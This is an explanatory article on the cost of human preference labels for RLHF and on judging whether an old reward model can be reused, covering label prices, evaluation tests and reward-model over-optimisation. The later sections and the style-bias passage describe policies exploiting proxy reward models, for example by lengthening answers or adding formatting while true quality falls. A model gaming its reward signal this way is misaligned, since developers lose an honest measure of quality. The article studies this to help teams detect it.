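Long answers take much longer to label than short texts. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed labellers who compared two long answers to a deliberately difficult question about a document. Choosing between the answers took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes. When labellers also marked the passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons, the average rose 9%, to 455 seconds. They had to read everything in either case, so a buyer who already pays for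 careful reading can get the marked passages and reasons at little extra cost. For short texts, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a 2026 study of hate speech on TikTok, paid for 26 hours of work to label 5,000 comments, about 19 seconds each.

Quality control adds to the cost before and during the main work. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), £72 of the £234 in wages went on a test and a pilot. For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people judged each pair independently. Labellers needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. They could search the web but not use language models. Buyers find it hard to be sure that vendors' labellers obey such a ban, according to *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects.

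Some finished comparisons turn out to be unusable. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each of 10,461 pairs. About 26% of the judgements were ties, which the researchers ignored in training and testing. Wang and colleagues removed a pair if any labeller thought neither answer was valid, or if even the three closest judgements were too far apart. They released pairs that averaged out to a tie but didn't train reward models on them. Ratings in the multilingual part of their dataset clustered around a tie, so that part probably lost more pairs than the others.

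The vendor's share is harder to estimate. In the TikTok study, Prolific, a platform for finding research participants, charged a fee equal to a third of the labellers' wages. A full-service vendor also manages the labellers and may take more. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, puts the gross margin of the labelling company Scale AI at 50% or more. That would mean the buyer pays at least two dollars for every dollar of direct cost. Interconnects, however, describes the industry's margins as small.

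### Published prices

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that a human comparison of two summaries of a Reddit post costs \$0.67. It multiplies the average length of the text, 304 words, by Google Cloud's list price of about \$0.11 per 50 words. The estimate excludes the cost of training labellers and any premium for experts. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives a lower figure of ¥6.3 per pair with three labellers, or roughly 30 US cents for each labeller's judgement.

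Today's comparisons involve more text. An average pair in HelpSteer3-Preference has about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 English words, counting the conversation and both answers. That is over 60% more than the 3,700 or so characters in its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference. At the 2023 rate, each labeller would cost about \$2.20 for an average HelpSteer3-Preference pair.

*Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites an older estimate of \$0.50 to \$1.00 for one human-labelled example of any kind, and compares this with the cost of training. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 short examples took one hour on a processor rented for \$1.75 an hour, or less than two hundredths of a cent per example. Training a reward model on longer texts would cost more, but labelling is so much more expensive than training that keeping the comparisons and retraining on a new backbone should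 save nearly as much money as keeping the checkpoint.

Banerjee and colleagues assume that each comparison costs \$1.30, the low end of their \$1.30 to \$1.55 range. They derived this figure from a 2022 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. The workers earned at least \$60,000 for about 39,000 conversations, or 45,000 by the count in the released dataset. The figure covers only labour, and the workers were doing a different job from comparing answers.

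Banerjee and colleagues apply the same \$1.30 to HelpSteer3-Preference, among other datasets. That is almost certainly too low, because several people judged each pair and wrote a justification. They tested other prices, but only from \$1.00 to \$1.60. A higher price would strengthen their conclusion that, on a small budget, AI-labelled pairs at one or two cents each are better value than human-labelled ones.

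Expert labelling costs more. *ExpertQA* (2023) paid people with formal training and at least three years' experience in their field \$15 an hour. They spent almost 14 minutes checking each answer, which comes to about \$3.50 per answer, although they assessed answers singly rather than comparing two. More recently, Sacra's *\$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* reports that the labelling company Mercor charges AI laboratories \$60 to \$200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates to grade model outputs. Neither Mercor nor its customers have confirmed these rates in public accounts, and the experts receive less than the laboratories pay. At the low end, Fortune (2024) reports that Kenyan workers earned less than \$2 an hour for labelling that helped make ChatGPT less toxic.

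Prices for languages other than English are hard to find. Wang and colleagues give none for their multilingual comparisons, which the vendor Translated managed. Translated pays its active labellers at least the local minimum wage, which varies greatly between the countries involved. Many of the labellers lived in China, South Korea and Taiwan, and others lived in Germany, France and Italy. Languages with few speakers online can also cost more per comparison, because the buyer must recruit and test labellers even for a small order. For example, Indonesian accounts for only about 170 of the dataset's comparisons, so a hypothetical setup cost of \$5,000 would add about \$30 to each.

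### Cost per usable comparison

One formula brings these parts together:

$$C = \frac{a + g + \dfrac{k\,w\,t\,(1+q)}{1-m} + \dfrac{F}{N}}{1-d}$$

The prompt costs $a$ and the two answers cost $g$. Each pair goes to $k$ labellers, who spend $t$ hours on it at an hourly wage of $w$. Quality control adds a fraction $q$ to the wages, and $m$ is the vendor's gross margin as a share of its price. One-off costs $F$, such as writing instructions and running a pilot, are spread over the $N$ comparisons collected. The discard share $d$ is the fraction of those comparisons that the buyer can't use.

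The following example takes values from the projects above where they exist and assumes the rest.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, $a$ | \$0.50 | Assumed |
| Two answers, $g$ | \$0.02 | Assumed |
| Labellers per pair, $k$ | 3 | Minimum for HelpSteer3-Preference |
| Time per labeller, $t$ | 419 seconds | CH-Wang and colleagues |
| Hourly wage, $w$ | \$15 | *ExpertQA* |
| Quality control, $q$ | 20% | Assumed |
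| Vendor margin, $m$ | 50% | Sacra, for Scale AI |
| One-off costs, $F/N$ | \$2.00 | Assumed: \$20,000 over 10,000 comparisons |
| Discard share, $d$ | 26% | Ties in MultiPref |

Three labellers earn \$5.24 between them. Quality control raises this to \$6.29, and the vendor's margin doubles it to \$12.57. The cost per usable comparison is then

$$C = \frac{0.50 + 0.02 + 12.57 + 2.00}{1 - 0.26} \approx 20.4$$

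or about \$20. One labeller's time on one pair costs only \$1.75, so a usable comparison costs almost twelve times as much as the most visible part of it. The inputs come from unrelated projects, and the total is an illustration of the arithmetic, not an estimate for any real dataset.

Using a single labeller per pair, with the other values unchanged, would lower the cost of a usable comparison to about \$9, though the labels would be noisier. Changing only the vendor margin, to 15%, would lower the cost to about \$13, while changing only the discard share, to 50%, would raise it to \$30. If the hourly charges that Sacra reports for Mercor replace the wage and the margin, the cost is between \$37 and \$117.

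The formula gives discarded and usable comparisons the same cost. This is right for ties, because labellers must read both answers before they can call a tie. But a team that rejects a bad prompt before anyone reads the answers loses only the cost of the prompt and perhaps of generating the answers, so checking prompts early is one of the cheaper ways to save money.

### Public datasets

Some comparisons are available free of charge. The table lists several public datasets and where their preferences came from.

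| Dataset | Comparisons | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | 385,000 | Votes on Reddit comments |
| Reddit summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | 64,832 | Paid labellers |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | Three to five paid labellers per pair |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | Two experts and two crowdworkers per pair |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | Three to five paid labellers per pair |

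These counts are not equivalent. Each pair in HelpSteer3-Preference received at least three judgements, so the dataset represents more than 121,000 judgements from a pool of over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Its 40,476 pairs also include the ties that Wang and colleagues left out of training.

SHP is the largest dataset in the table, but it infers preferences from Reddit scores instead of asking people to compare two answers. It treats a comment as preferred to an earlier one if the later comment has a higher score. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on SHP, and an AI judge rated all three worse than before training. Removing low-scoring comments and restricting the topics didn't solve the problem. The researchers suggest that Reddit scores also depend on humour and visibility, and that forum comments don't read like a chatbot's answers. Models trained on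 the paid comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference improved steadily as the amount of data grew, so free labels can be less useful than paid ones.

Wang and colleagues released HelpSteer3-Preference under a licence that allows commercial use, so a company could train a reward model on it without buying labels. However, the dataset might not cover what the company needs. The multilingual part has 8,063 comparisons in 13 languages. Chinese makes up 30% of the comparisons, and Swahili is absent. The answers came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so a new policy may make different mistakes from those people judged.

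Some companies get new comparisons from their users without paying annotators. Arena, a website that ranks language models, lets people use the models for free and asks them to choose between two answers. Sacra reports that Arena had more than 5 million monthly users by 2025. Lambert mentions that ChatGPT has also asked users to choose between two answers. A company with that many users can collect preferences on its current model's answers, but not in a country where it is still preparing to launch, because it has no users there.

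### Buying from a vendor

At the rates in the worked example, collecting as many comparisons as HelpSteer3-Preference contains would cost about \$550,000. Lambert's example of a smaller vendor contract is about \$500,000. Interconnects puts data bills for developers at the top of the market above \$10 million, although these include other kinds of data.

Lambert's smaller contract runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and the vendor first agree on detailed instructions. In the first weeks they correct misunderstandings about the task, and the buyer often discards a large part of those early batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the new comparisons should be visibly improving the model. A buyer without a working training pipeline can't check this in time to ask the vendor for changes.

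Getting a contract can take time. Vendors have a limited supply of labellers and favour large or well-known customers. They schedule high-demand work, such as mathematics and coding, weeks in advance. According to Lambert, some vendors have delivered the data they owed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

This schedule is a problem when the model is late. Spending \$500,000 evenly over six weeks comes to about \$83,000 a week. If an improved model arrives two weeks after the labellers start, the buyer has spent roughly \$170,000 labelling answers from a model it already plans to replace. The buyer may be unable to postpone the work, because the vendor has assigned its labellers to other customers for the following weeks.

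Lambert saw something similar at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Over six weeks, his team bought comparisons of answers from models it was training. It was the team's first attempt, and the comparisons didn't meaningfully improve results on its tests. In the last weeks, he writes in Interconnects, the team had to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in.

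A buyer who wants on-policy data has to repeat even a contract that goes well, because each comparison concerns two particular answers and a later model may produce neither. Meta therefore collected comparisons for Llama 2 in successive batches. In Lambert's view, example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't have this problem, because people write them without reference to any particular model's output.

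Stale comparisons raise the real cost just as discarded ones do. If half of the usable comparisons in the worked example stop helping when the policy changes, each one that still helps has cost \$41 instead of \$20. But old comparisons may still be useful, and Stiennon and colleagues kept using theirs. To estimate the loss, a buyer has to measure how well a reward model trained on the old comparisons ranks the new policy's answers.

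### How little laboratories disclose

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully public human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names the HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases. Contracts are part of the reason so little is public, because their default terms often forbid buyers to publish the data. Even Wang and colleagues, who describe their instructions, filters and vendors in detail, don't give the price or the number of pairs they removed, so readers can't work out what share was discarded.

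Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, added up estimated 2024 revenues for labelling companies including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. The total was about 3.1 times the cost of the computation used to train six leading models released that year. This ratio is probably too high, because the revenues cover all of the vendors' customers and every kind of work, including some unrelated to language models, while the computing costs cover only the final training runs. Preference comparisons are an unknown share of the revenue.

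Outsiders can therefore be more confident about how many comparisons a reused reward model saves than about how much money it saves. Avoiding 10,000 new comparisons would save \$6,700 at the 2023 list price and about \$204,000 at the cost in the worked example.

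## How can one tell whether a reward model is good enough to reuse?

Reuse saves labels only if the old reward model can still be used to train a good policy. A team can check this in four ways, each of which takes more resources than the one before.

### Four tests, from cheapest to most expensive

The easiest test is pair accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. It needs only labels and a few minutes of computation. On old comparisons, however, it measures only how well the reward model scores the old policy's answers. Pair accuracy also counts every mistake equally and ignores how far apart the two scores are.

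The next test, best-of-n, has the reward model pick from n answers by the new policy and checks whether its picks are better than the policy's average answer. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used questions with checkable answers and had four language models answer each one 32 times. More candidates raise the chance that one is right, but also the chance that the reward model scores a wrong one highest. On a set of programming problems, many reward models picked worse answers as the number of candidates grew.

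Testing a reward model with best-of-n can miss problems that only appear when it is used to train a policy. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and two alternatives did about equally well in best-of-n, but the alternatives soon made the policy worse under PPO.

A team can find such problems by running reinforcement learning with the reward model and testing the resulting policy. This requires a full training run, and a bad result may come from the training settings instead of the reward model. The team also needs a way to evaluate the policy that is independent of the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against evaluating a policy only with the reward model that trained it, because the policy has learned to raise that model's score.

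The most expensive test is the human win rate, in which people compare the trained policy's answers with another model's without knowing which is which. This comes closest to measuring what the team wants to know, but the result is an average that depends on the people and prompts chosen. A policy can win overall because it is better at casual chat, even if it has become worse at mathematics. Raters may also prefer answers for their length and formatting.

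### Label noise limits measured accuracy

Suppose a reward model picks the better answer in 80% of pairs, the labels are right in 75%, and the two sets of mistakes are independent. The reward model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.80 \times 0.75 + 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.65$$

Its measured accuracy is 65%, and even a perfect reward model would get only 75%.

The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, as did the summary raters in Gehrmann's comparison, which shows roughly how noisy real labels are. Two people agree less often than either is right, because a mistake by either one can make them disagree. If each is right with probability $q$, independently of the other, they agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Setting this to 0.73 gives $q \approx 0.84$, so a perfect reward model would match about 84% of single labels.

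The same reasoning can correct a measured accuracy $m$:

$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{m - (1-q)}{2q-1}$$

If each labeller's choice is correct 84% of the time ($q = 0.84$), the InstructGPT reward model's 69.6% accuracy at predicting new labellers' choices corresponds to a true accuracy of about 79%. Taking the majority vote of three such labellers would raise the highest score a perfect reward model could get from 84% to about 93%.

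The correction assumes that each pair has a better answer on which most people would agree. It also depends heavily on the reward model's errors being independent of the errors in the labels. In the first example, if the reward model was wrong only on pairs where the label was also wrong, its measured accuracy would be 95%. If the model and the label were never wrong on the same pair, it would be 55%. A reward model and its labellers may well both overrate long answers, which would make the reward model look better than it is.

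Agreement also depends on which pairs are judged. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which one answer meets a particular user's wishes and the other was designed not to. People and an AI judge favoured the same answer in 97.5% of these pairs. A team should therefore have a second person label some of its own test pairs instead of relying on a published agreement rate.

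### Style and substance

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) was designed to separate the effects of style and content on a reward model's scores. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer, so a reward model couldn't do well just by favouring text from a stronger language model. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

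Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is easy if the correct answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the incorrect answer is the more elaborate one.

The reward model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. On hard comparisons in mathematics and code, it was right 28.4% and 30.7% of the time, far worse than guessing. Another model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, did better on hard comparisons (69.4%) than on easy ones (57.5%), which suggests that it favours short answers.

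The hard comparisons matter for reuse even if the new policy writes all its answers in one style, because reinforcement learning can change that style. If adding headings raises the reward more than fixing errors does, the policy will learn to add headings.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

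The researchers' explanation is that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic answer because it had bullet points. This happened in 59% of its correct verdicts on one benchmark, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them, so the exact percentages depend on one model's judgement.

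A reward model can also fail as a teacher when it ranks every pair correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, start from the fact that reinforcement learning compares each answer's score with the policy's average score. If the answers that the policy usually writes all score nearly the same, there is little to learn from, even if their order is perfect. The researchers measure this spread with the reward variance:

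$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers drawn independently from the policy $\pi$. Suppose the policy writes three answers to the question about the blue sky, and two reward models, A and B, score them:

| Answer | Share of the policy's answers | Score from A | Score from B |
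|---|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh scattering | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Vague but true | 49% | 0 | 0.98 |
| False | 1% | −1 | −1 |

Both reward models rank all three pairs correctly and use the same range of scores. In best-of-n, they would always pick the same answer. But the reward variance is 0.27 for A and only 0.04 for B. The Rayleigh answer scores 0.51 above the policy's average under A but only 0.03 above it under B, so B pushes the policy towards that answer about 17 times more weakly.

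Which reward model is better for training depends on the policy. A weaker policy might write only the vague and the false answer, equally often. A's scores for these two answers differ by 1 and B's by 1.98, so B gives this policy the stronger signal.

Razin and colleagues prove general versions of both points. Their main theorem is that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The limit applies to raising true quality as well as the reward model's score.

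A second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that is wrong about almost every pair. A third shows that the faster of two reward models can become the slower one when the starting policy changes. The proofs assume exact gradients, which nobody can compute for a real language model, and the last two also assume a simplified policy that can adjust the probability of each answer separately.

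Multiplying all the scores by ten raises their variance a hundredfold, but it doesn't solve the problem because it also amplifies the noise in the gradient estimates. When Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in early experiments, the pattern of results stayed the same.

For their main experiments, they fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy and used a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six, with all scores on a common scale.

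| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass over the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was deliberately built to be accurate but useless for training, so the negative correlation may not be typical. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because a policy that follows an inaccurate reward model eventually stops improving or gets worse.

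The third row is the closest to an ordinary case of reuse. This reward model has an accuracy of 76.2% on UltraFeedback, the highest of the five trained models. But on the answers the policy writes, its accuracy is 58.7%, and its reward variance is half that of the model trained on the policy's own answers.

Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. High variance alone was not enough. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its score the most, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise with that score.

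Some of a reward model's errors matter less than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that misjudging an answer the policy almost never writes has a negligible effect. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help, since the policy might otherwise settle on it. Adjusting pair accuracy for the likely harm of each error usually made it a better predictor of training results, although the correlation could still be weak.

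### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Frick and colleagues tested this with human votes. Nine reward models each labelled the same set of answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the team used each set of labels to train a copy of that model with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) then cast 12,190 votes between the resulting policies and three models without this training. The best policy scored 1216 and the starting model scored 1178, which means the policy would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model.

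The team compared these results with many measurements of the reward models. Those measurements became a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. Pair accuracy on 16,038 earlier Arena votes was the best predictor of the results, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, such as coding or hard prompts. With only nine reward models, a rough 95% interval for the 0.77 is 0.2 to 0.95.

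RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. The team had picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, and a test often stops predicting anything within a group selected for high scores on it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that PPO results level off among reasonably good reward models.

Liu and colleagues compared RM-Bench scores with policies trained by PPO and found a correlation of 0.55, against 0.21 for RewardBench. They had only four reward models, and a correlation of 0.55 could still be chance ($p = 0.07$). Five of the reward models in the Arena experiment also appear among RM-Bench's top twenty:

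| Reward model | RM-Bench average | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 69.5% | 1172 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 69.0% | 1200 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 68.3% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67.1% | 1204 |

The reward model with the lowest RM-Bench average produced the most popular policy of the five. The averages are close together, and Arena voters may like the styles that RM-Bench penalises. Still, a team that chose the reward model with the highest RM-Bench average would have seen no improvement in votes.

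Prediction is even harder when users want different things. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, both answers in each pair are of good general quality, but only one meets the user's personal criteria. The best model without access to those criteria chose correctly 75.94% of the time in its best subject area. When given the criteria, the same model chose correctly about 98% of the time or more.

The team then used six reward models with a small Qwen policy. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and final quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Neither is significant at the 5% level, which requires about 0.89 with six reward models, although Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor. The least accurate reward model gave the second-best final quality under both methods. Best-of-16 improved the answers with all six, but PPO made the policy worse with two of them.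 The PPO runs had no KL penalty, which probably made such failures more likely.

### A label audit

Because published scores predict so little about a particular policy, a team needs fresh comparisons of that policy's answers. The number depends on the precision it wants. For an accuracy near $p$ and a margin of error $E$ at 95% confidence, the usual formula gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{E^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.70 \times 0.30}{0.03^2} \approx 896$$

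About 900 comparisons are therefore enough to estimate an accuracy near 70% to within 3 percentage points. Ma and colleagues had 767 to 1,074 pairs per subject area, with margins of 2.7 to 3.6 points. At the \$20 per usable comparison in the earlier example, an audit of this size costs about \$18,000, less than a tenth of the price of 10,000 new comparisons. Halving the margin would take four times as many labels.

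The formula assumes independent pairs, so the team should draw 900 different prompts from real use and have the new policy answer each one twice. Picking only pairs with an obvious winner would inflate the measured accuracy. The margin applies only to the whole sample. If 90 of the 900 prompts are about code, the margin for code is more than 9 points. Measuring accuracy in a second language with the same precision would take another 900 prompts in that language.

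Correcting for label noise widens the margin of error. If labels are right 84% of the time, a measured accuracy of 70% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 80%, give or take 4.4 points. Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is more efficient than testing them on separate samples, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on a fifth of 900 pairs, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points, compared with more than 4 for separate samples.

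The team can also use the same prompts to measure reward variance, which needs no labels. It has the policy write several more answers to each prompt, scores them, and compares the spread with that of other candidate reward models on a common scale. An audited accuracy close to 50% is enough to reject a reward model. If the accuracy is 70% and the spread is wide enough, the team still needs a best-of-n test and a short training run before it cancels the order for new labels.

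## Why does a reward model lose accuracy as the policy changes?

As reinforcement learning changes the policy, the reward model has to score answers that are less and less like the ones people compared. Researchers call this distribution shift, which means that a model is used on data that differ from its training data.

The shift does more harm because training keeps the reward model's mistakes from cancelling out. Each update makes overrated answers more common and underrated ones rarer, so overrated answers can come to dominate the policy's output even if the policy hardly ever wrote them at first.

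*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that extra length is always good. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping, which the researchers had seen happen in other experiments.

Random error in the scores has a milder effect. Suppose the score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then

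$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has a third of the variance of quality, quality rises by 0.75 points for each extra point of score. Quality therefore falls short of the score but never declines as the score rises. For quality to decline, the link between score and quality must weaken as the policy changes, and Gao and colleagues consider distribution shift the main reason for this.

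### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation directly would take many human labels, because people would have to judge the policy's answers again at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, in place of human labellers. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair marked as preferred. The researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold reward model.

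One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold reward model. Best-of-100 picked an answer about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold reward model. Best-of-30,000 picked one about potholes, which scored 0.55 with the gold reward model, higher than the sponge. Scores on a single question are noisy, and the gold reward model also scores some answers oddly.

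### Where true reward peaks

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed a smooth curve. Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the policy by the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so $d$ grows very slowly with $n$. The average gold score $R$, counted from zero at the initial policy, fitted these two formulas:

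$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how much true reward the policy gains per unit of distance, and $\beta$ describes how quickly that gain shrinks as the policy moves away from its starting point. Both depend on the proxy and on the optimisation method. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold right at the start, because its slope there is infinite.

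True reward peaks where the derivative with respect to $d$ is zero. For best-of-n,

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

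With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.12$ for best-of-n, the true reward peaks at 0.75 when $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. At 60,000 answers it has fallen only to 0.70. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.20$ give a peak true reward of 1.48 at a KL divergence of 55. Raising $\beta$ to 0.22 lowers the peak to 1.24 and moves it to a KL divergence of 32. With a slightly less robust reward model, the true reward can therefore start falling much sooner, and the developer won't notice from the proxy's score, which keeps rising past the peak.

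The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

Two of Gao and colleagues' results are relevant to reusing a reward model. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak true reward at almost the same KL divergence as one from the same family with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy didn't exploit the proxy sooner. But they tested only those two sizes. The KL penalty also did less than its usual justification suggests. At any given KL divergence, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty, so adding it was much like stopping training early. They caution that the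 penalty result could depend on their training settings.

### What later work changed

These experiments used GPT-3 models and no new human labels, so the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are of historical interest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall of true reward for DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the existence of a peak is more certain than the exact shape of the curve.

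Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain in true reward then has an upper limit:

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

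Here $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. No training method can do better than picking the best of the answers that suit the prompt, and the expected maximum of $m$ normal draws grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{\log m}$.

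To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. In the formula with $p = 1$, doubling the comparisons from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the limit by about 3%.

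This suggests that collecting more comparisons of the same policy's answers soon yields little improvement. It doesn't show how much comparisons of a new policy's answers would help, because every answer in the experiment came from one policy that the researchers kept fixed. The formula also can't be used to set a KL limit for PPO, which reaches the same gain as best-of-n only at a much larger KL divergence.

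### Weekly labels at Anthropic and Meta

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that their reward model became less accurate when both answers in a pair had high scores. They suggest this happened because good answers are harder to tell apart, pairs of them have similar scores, and the training data contained few of them. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) attributes the shortage to the initial model, which wrote the answers for comparison and seldom wrote any that deserved a high score.

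Bai and colleagues also detected over-optimisation without a gold reward model. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to check it. Their scores were similar until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. A team considering reuse could copy this test without buying labels, but it would not detect errors that both reward models share.

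They already had 96,000 comparisons on helpfulness, using answers from their initial model and from best-of-n sampling. To remedy the loss of accuracy, they collected 22,000 more over about five weeks, using answers from policies trained with RLHF, and updated the reward model and the policies roughly every week. At the earlier estimate of \$9 per comparison with a single labeller, those 22,000 would cost about \$200,000.

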